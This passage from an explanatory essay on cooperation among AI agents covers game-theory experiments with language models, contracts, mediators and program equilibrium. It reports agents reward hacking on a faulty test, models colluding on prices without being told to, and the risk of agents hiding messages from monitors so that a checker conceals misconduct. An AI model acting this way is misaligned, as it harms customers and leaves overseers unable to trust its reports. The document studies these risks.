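The researchers asked for selfish strategies, so the experiment does not show how often such strategies would appear unprompted. Group size also changed the payoffs. In the public-goods game, a player who contributed 1 got back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Larger groups may therefore have done worse partly because each player lost more by contributing.

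Imitation can also favour cooperators. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more in the collective-risk dilemma. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and whoever contributes least earns more than the others, even if this makes the group fail; Qwen did best in this case. In a population of 30 that formed new groups of six at random, members of successful groups could earn more than members of failed ones. Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, did best in this larger population when the risk was 50% or 90%.

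Agents in a group can also behave worse than agents working alone, even when they have no one to imitate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code that passed it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, when the teams had no earlier work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

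### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues then compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose records the models could see. They also let models sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator.

The mediator publishes its rule in advance. In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. Ann then never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If Ben delegates, she gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If he doesn't, both choices give her the same payoff.

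A contract can go further by making anyone who defects on a cooperator pay the victim 3. Ann then gets 2 instead of 5 if she defects while Ben cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if she cooperates while he defects. This makes both greed and fear negative, so cooperating becomes her dominant strategy. In the experiment, the models proposed the contracts and mediators' rules themselves and then voted on them.

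The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four dilemmas. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | Not calculated |
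| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection greatly increased cooperation when an arrangement supported it, but otherwise reduced it. This suggests that imitation is dangerous mainly when defectors earn more. Repeated play is especially useful because it needs no outside authority, while a contract needs someone to enforce the payments and a mediator needs everyone's trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, above both the 50% equilibrium threshold and the 67% safety threshold for the payoffs used.

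Reputation did little to encourage cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In their explanations, they mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions 58% of the time, more than under any other arrangement. That points to fear, though the models may also have had trouble using the records, since giving them more information made the results worse.

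### Programs that read each other

People have to judge each other's intentions from words and behaviour, but a program can sometimes read another program's code. Clifton lists this ability to model other agents as one way machines could change cooperation, along with the abilities to make binding commitments and to modify themselves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of a *program equilibrium*, in which players choose programs that can read each other's code and then make decisions on the players' behalf.

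Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to play their prisoner's dilemma. One possible program is:

*If the other program's text is exactly the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Call this the matching program. The table gives Ann's payoff.

| Ann's program | Ben's is the matching program | Ben's always defects | Ben's always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 3 | 1 | 5 |
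| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If both submit the matching program, each gets 3 and neither can gain by switching, so they can cooperate even if they play only once. Ann can't free ride on Ben's cooperation, because any change she makes to her program causes his to defect. Ben can't exploit her either, because her program never cooperates with one that defects. By choosing the matching program instead of one that always defects, she gains 2 if Ben does the same and loses nothing if he doesn't.

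But the matching program is fragile. If Ben adds a space or words the same rule differently, the two programs defect on each other, so Ann and Ben must agree on the exact text beforehand. If ten players use a program that cooperates only when all ten texts match, one typo can end cooperation for everyone.

A program could instead simulate the other program and copy its choice. If Ann's and Ben's programs both do this, neither ever reaches a decision, because each simulation contains another. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating in, say, one case in ten, and simulates the other program in the rest. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating, and the programs above it copy that choice, so both players cooperate. The two programs no longer need the same text. However, Ann faces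 a small risk of exploitation, since against a program that always defects she now averages 0.9 instead of 1.

Both methods assume that Ann sees the program Ben will use. He could show her one and run another, or change it after she has looked. Checking is even harder with language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, and on instructions that users may want to keep private. Two assistants could use the same model even though one has been told to share and the other to take everything it can.

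Exact copies might cooperate without reading any code. If Ann knows that Ben is an exact copy of her in the same position, she can expect him to choose whatever she chooses. They will then both get 3 by cooperating or both get 1 by defecting, which seems a good reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason, because her choice does not cause his, and whatever he does, she would get more by defecting. The households in the energy experiment were run by copies of one model, but their instructions said only that they had the same role. The experiment therefore doesn't show what copies would do if they knew that they were copies.

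The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In a game of chicken, each player wants to be the first to commit to not giving way, and software might do this much faster than people can. Clifton warns of *commitment races*, in which AI systems or their owners rush to commit to threats before their rivals do. If two agents commit at the same moment, both may have to carry out their threats, which neither wanted. If each side can watch the other, it may notice a dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but a commitment is also more useful as a threat when the other side can see it.

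### When agents cooperate against people

Cooperation between agents can harm other people. Suppose Ann and Ben are agents that set prices for two competing shops, with the same payoffs as before, and that cooperating means charging a high price. If both use the matching program, each shop gets 3 instead of 1, and their customers pay more. The agents don't need to exchange messages, so an investigator looking for evidence of a price-fixing agreement might find only that the shops use the same software.

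Language models can collude without using such programs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in simulated markets in which models reached collusive outcomes or divided the market between them without being told to. Economists had already raised this concern about simpler pricing software. Reid and colleagues also worry that agents could hide messages to one another from the people monitoring them. Hidden messages are especially concerning when a company uses one AI agent to check another's work, because the checker could help conceal misconduct instead of reporting it.

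Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders, which is a strong objection to treating it as a goal in itself. The scores in GovSim, the energy experiment and CoopEval measure only how well the players do. A model that learned to get high scores in such games might also be good at fixing prices. To find out, researchers would need games that include customers or other outsiders who can lose when the players cooperate.

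The objection is weaker against rules that people can inspect. Willis and colleagues' method describes each strategy in words and implements it in code, so developers can read both and reject a strategy before anyone uses it. A platform could then allow a program that holds back requests when a service is crowded, and ban one that raises a shop's prices whenever its competitor does.
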